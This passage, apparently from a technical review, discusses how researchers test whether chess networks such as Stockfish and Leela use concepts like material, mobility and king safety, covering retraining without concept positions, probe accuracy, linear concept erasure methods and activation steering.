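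| Measure how the preferred moves would change the concept | Nothing | What the network chooses, for whatever reason |

### Retraining Stockfish's network

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), trained the small network of Stockfish 15.1 on positions generated by Leela Chess Zero. They also trained six more versions, each without the positions that showed one particular concept. The training script replaced each discarded position with another, so the batches kept their full size. Removing a concept always excluded less than 14% of the dataset.

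Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. The table gives the loss in Elo rating points. A player rated 100 points below the opponent should score about 36%.

| Positions withheld from training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
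| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson made up the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and the loss in playing strength for it is indistinguishable from zero. This control suggests that withholding positions doesn't by itself weaken a network much. But the error margins presumably reflect only chance in the games, and two networks trained on the same data can also differ in strength. Training the regular network several times would show by how much.

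The retrained networks also changed in fairly specific ways. A regression of the evaluation on piece counts showed that the network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop. The network trained without one-sided queens valued a queen at about half a pawn less. By contrast, the network trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight.

Half a pawn is a small error for a network that never trained on positions where only one side has a queen. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions, perhaps those with two queens against one, so filtering the training data this way doesn't delete the concept. The Elo loss depends on both how much worse the network's evaluations become and how often those evaluations matter in a game.

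### What the probes found in the retrained networks

Pálsson and Björnsson trained probes on a million Lichess positions, using the activations after the network's second layer. In the regular network, accuracy was highest for the queen advantage and lowest for the dark-square pawns. It was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, but withholding the bishop pair lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo, compared with only 10.0 for the knight pair, a difference well outside the margins of error. Concepts that are about equally easy to read from a layer can therefore differ greatly in how much they matter to play.

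In the retrained networks, accuracy fell noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. A probe could therefore still detect a knight-pair advantage in a network that had never trained on one. Ravichander and colleagues, whom Pálsson and Björnsson cite, had shown that a probe may predict some properties of a concept withheld from the training data. The simplest explanation here is that the probe combined information about individual knights.

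Pálsson and Björnsson then asked how well the probe results predict the Elo losses. The errors in the table come from predicting each concept's loss with a linear model fitted to the other five.

| What predicts the Elo loss | Linear probe: correlation | Linear probe: average error | Neural probe: correlation | Neural probe: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 | 9.6 Elo | 0.73 | 8.8 Elo |
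| Drop from the regular to an untrained network | 0.64 | 10.5 Elo | 0.72 | 8.9 Elo |
| Drop from the regular to the retrained network | 0.83 | 5.7 Elo | 0.92 | 3.7 Elo |

Guessing that each concept's Elo loss equals the average of the other five, without using the probes, gives an error of 10.2 Elo (calculated from the published losses). Predictions based on a linear probe's accuracy are only slightly better. Predictions based on the drop after retraining are clearly better, but the evidence is weak because there are only six concepts. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69 and 0.06 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83.

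The drop in probe accuracy from the regular network to the retrained one should be a better measure than accuracy alone, because subtracting cancels the contribution of material. Suppose that material alone lets a probe for the bishop pair reach 70% in both networks, and that the probe reaches 85% in the regular network and 70% in the retrained one (invented figures). The 15-point difference then comes from something the regular network learned from the withheld positions. This only works if retraining does not change how the network encodes material. The drop could also occur because the retrained network never trained on positions of this kind, and its activations on them may be less orderly.

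A linear probe can also lose accuracy while the network still encodes the information. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a board from 768 numbers to 32 and reconstruct it from those 32, which it eventually did almost perfectly. During training, the accuracy of a linear probe on the 32 numbers peaked and then declined, both for "White has a queen" and for "White's queen is on its starting square". The 32 numbers must still have contained this information, because the network used them to reconstruct the board. A neural probe's accuracy tracked the accuracy of the reconstruction more closely.

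The main limitation for the present question is that all six concepts depend on which pieces are left or the colour of the squares they stand on, and none is mobility, space or king safety. The method would be hard to extend to these, because every position has some mobility. Withholding positions with a large mobility lead would also remove many with a large material lead. A researcher could instead withhold positions in which mobility is far from what material predicts. The network would then have little reason to learn mobility separately, but it might lose a lot of its training data.

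Pálsson and Björnsson warn that they may have removed other valuable concepts along with the intended ones. For example, positions with only one queen include many unusual trades, such as a queen for two rooks, so part of the 31.6 Elo lost by removing the queen advantage concept may come from worse judgement of unequal material in general.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Retraining a network for every concept is expensive. Linear erasure is much cheaper because it edits the activations of a trained network. After subtracting the average activations, the researcher multiplies the rest by a matrix *P* that satisfies

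$$P\,\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{z},c)=0$$

Linear concept removal multiplies the activations by a matrix so that no linear probe can predict the concept better than by guessing its average. Many matrices meet this condition. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that the established method LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least.

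*P* deletes the direction of the concept's pattern, which includes the effects of everything correlated with the concept. Erasing mobility from a layer that encodes only material therefore deletes material completely. If the network then plays worse, a researcher could easily conclude that it had been using mobility, although the layer had no separate representation of mobility.

A layer that encodes both concepts also loses information about material. Let the two correlate at 0.6 and write material as

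$$m = 0.6\,c + v, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(v)=1-0.6^2=0.64$$

After the erasure, no linear function of the activations correlates with *c*, so a material probe can predict only *v*. Its r² can't exceed 0.64, however large the layer is. Slater found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space. At that correlation, erasing mobility would limit the r² of a probe for control of space to 0.31. These drops follow from the correlation in the sample, so they aren't evidence that the network links the two concepts.

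### Erasers that protect a second concept

Holsteg and colleagues developed a method called SPLICE, which adds the requirement that the activations keep their covariance with a second concept. We can work out what it does in a layer whose first activation equals material and whose second equals mobility:

| Method | First activation becomes | Second activation becomes | Covariance of the first with material | Best r² for material |
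|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | *m* | *c* | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE | *m* − 0.6*c* | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SPLICE | 1.56 (*m* − 0.6*c*) | 0.94 (*m* − 0.6*c*) | 1 | 0.64 |

SPLICE restores the covariance with material by amplifying the material signal that remains, but it can't recover the part that LEACE also deletes. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe refitted without a regularization penalty makes the same predictions after either method. The choice of method matters if the probe has a penalty, or if the researcher leaves the rest of the network unchanged and examines its output.

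In this example, SPLICE has a side effect that complicates testing whether the network uses mobility. It puts a remnant of the material signal into the second activation, from which later layers may read mobility. A change in the network's play could then come from that misplaced signal rather than from the loss of mobility.

The published results also suggest that the protection is imprecise. In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues tried to stop language models from relying on gender stereotypes about professions while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". In the original Llama 2 7B, one extra unit of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 12.1 after LEACE and rose to 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLICE. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, which would be a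 serious drawback in chess, where probe scores for several concepts peak before the last layers.

Other methods try to limit damage to the remaining concepts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses a second projection to protect a list of named concepts in image models, and finds that erasure without this projection noticeably interferes with unrelated concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) suppresses activation values strongly if they are distinctive of the target concept and weakly if other concepts share them. Mobility and material probably share many values, so trying to remove mobility this way might leave much of it in place.

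Researchers often don't know which concepts need protecting. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) address this in *MANCE* by restricting edits to directions in which natural activations vary. Their method trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and calculates the change to each set of activations that would most affect the probe's output. It then keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, giving more weight to the directions that vary most. They report that, across 119 text and image settings, restricted edits gave a better trade-off between erasing the target concept and preserving others than unrestricted edits did.

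This addresses the worry of McGrath and colleagues that an intervention may push a chess network into states that no real position produces, but it may not separate correlated concepts. In the layer with one activation for material and one for mobility, suppose that nearby activations have the same correlation of 0.6, and that an edit based only on the probe would change mobility alone. The extra weight goes to the direction in which both concepts rise or fall together, so the actual edit changes material by a third as much as mobility.

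Linear erasure can also remove too little. Pálsson and Björnsson cite earlier work on language models in which later layers recovered some of the erased information, presumably from nonlinear traces. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets a stricter goal: the edited activations should contain almost no information about the concept, even if other information is lost. Anyone who can reconstruct the board can count the attacked squares, so perfectly erasing mobility would also destroy much of the information about the board.

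These erasers come from work on text and images, and nobody appears to have published a test of one on a chess network.

### Amplifying concept vectors

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* amplifies a concept instead of removing it. The study pushes AlphaZero's activations along a concept vector and checks whether the network then finds the right move in 100 positions that call for the concept. Amplification could improve the results, and vectors with higher test accuracy helped more. The study treats this as evidence that test accuracy reflects how well a vector captures the concept's meaning.

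The improvement is evidence that the direction affects AlphaZero's moves. It is weaker evidence about which concept the direction represents, because a direction for a correlated concept could help in the same puzzles. For example, if the direction for open files mostly encoded attacking chances, it should also help in puzzles about king attacks. Amplifying each direction on every other concept's puzzles would test for this.

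Probes can also help check for side effects. Jiao and colleagues amplified features in Maia-2, then applied their previously trained probes to the altered activations to test whether the concepts were still as easy to detect. A researcher who amplifies mobility could do the same with probes for material, space and king safety. If the material probe's output also rises, either the intervention has changed the network's representation of material or the probe partly responds to mobility. The second explanation is less likely if the material probe was trained on a decorrelated dataset.

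Behavioural tests can also check whether a network uses a concept, without changing its activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* combines probes of a Hex agent with tests of whether the agent can use a concept to win. By the end of training, the agent could do this with every concept that helps a player. Its success rate rose earlier with search than when the network chose moves alone, so a test of the full engine can attribute to the network an ability that comes from the search.

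### What Leela's layers prefer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies the moves that each layer of a Leela network would choose. The network has 15 layers. To read the preferences of one of them, the study switches off everything that later layers would add and passes the activations to the normal move output. This gives each legal move *m* a probability π. The preference for a Stockfish term *c* is the average change in that term:

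$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

where *s* is the current position and *s*<sub>m</sub> the position after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 units and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is +1.

The study averaged these preferences over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onwards, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

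Material dominates Stockfish's total, so the study also plots the total without the material term. Subtracting the term doesn't hold material constant, so a layer that only favored captures would still appear sensitive to several other terms. Restricting the average to moves that don't capture or promote would keep the piece counts fixed.

The curves' heights can't be compared across terms, because many terms stay at zero when the relevant pieces are missing, which pulls their averages towards zero. The study also reports that Stockfish 8's endgame terms for space and the queen are zero in every position. This confirms that AlphaZero's concept vectors for those terms, which had identical scores of 0.3 to 0.4, had nothing to detect.

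None of this measures what a layer represents, because a layer whose output favors castling would also appear to favor king safety, even if it encoded nothing about attackers or pawn shelter.

### Steering Leela away from safety

The same study then tested whether the shift towards safety affects play. In some puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. For each term and layer, the study calculated the direction in activation space that would most increase the final output's preference for the term, and added or subtracted that direction on all 64 squares.

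The best intervention reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer. It raised the share of 10,000 puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of 8,595 other puzzles that the network had solved in an earlier layer and then got wrong. Random directions helped much less. The puzzles contain many sacrifices, which gives a less cautious network an advantage it may not have in ordinary games.

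*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also checks for a confound, which chess intervention studies rarely do. Steering against a safety term might work only because it promotes captures, checks or sacrifices. For 31 terms, the study measured how well a change in the term identifies such moves. Terms that identified them better tended to recover more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety terms recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, recovered only slightly more than predicted.

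This is fairly good evidence that something beyond the type of move matters. It doesn't establish that Leela represents threats as a separate concept, because the study chose each direction for its effect on the output. The direction for the opponent's threats could encode a general willingness to take risks.

The study treats the agreement among the four safety terms as supporting evidence because Stockfish defines them independently. The terms still overlap, since the same pieces can create threats and attack the king. If the four steering directions are nearly parallel, the four results are effectively a single result. A researcher could measure the angles between the directions, then steer along the part of each that the other three don't share.
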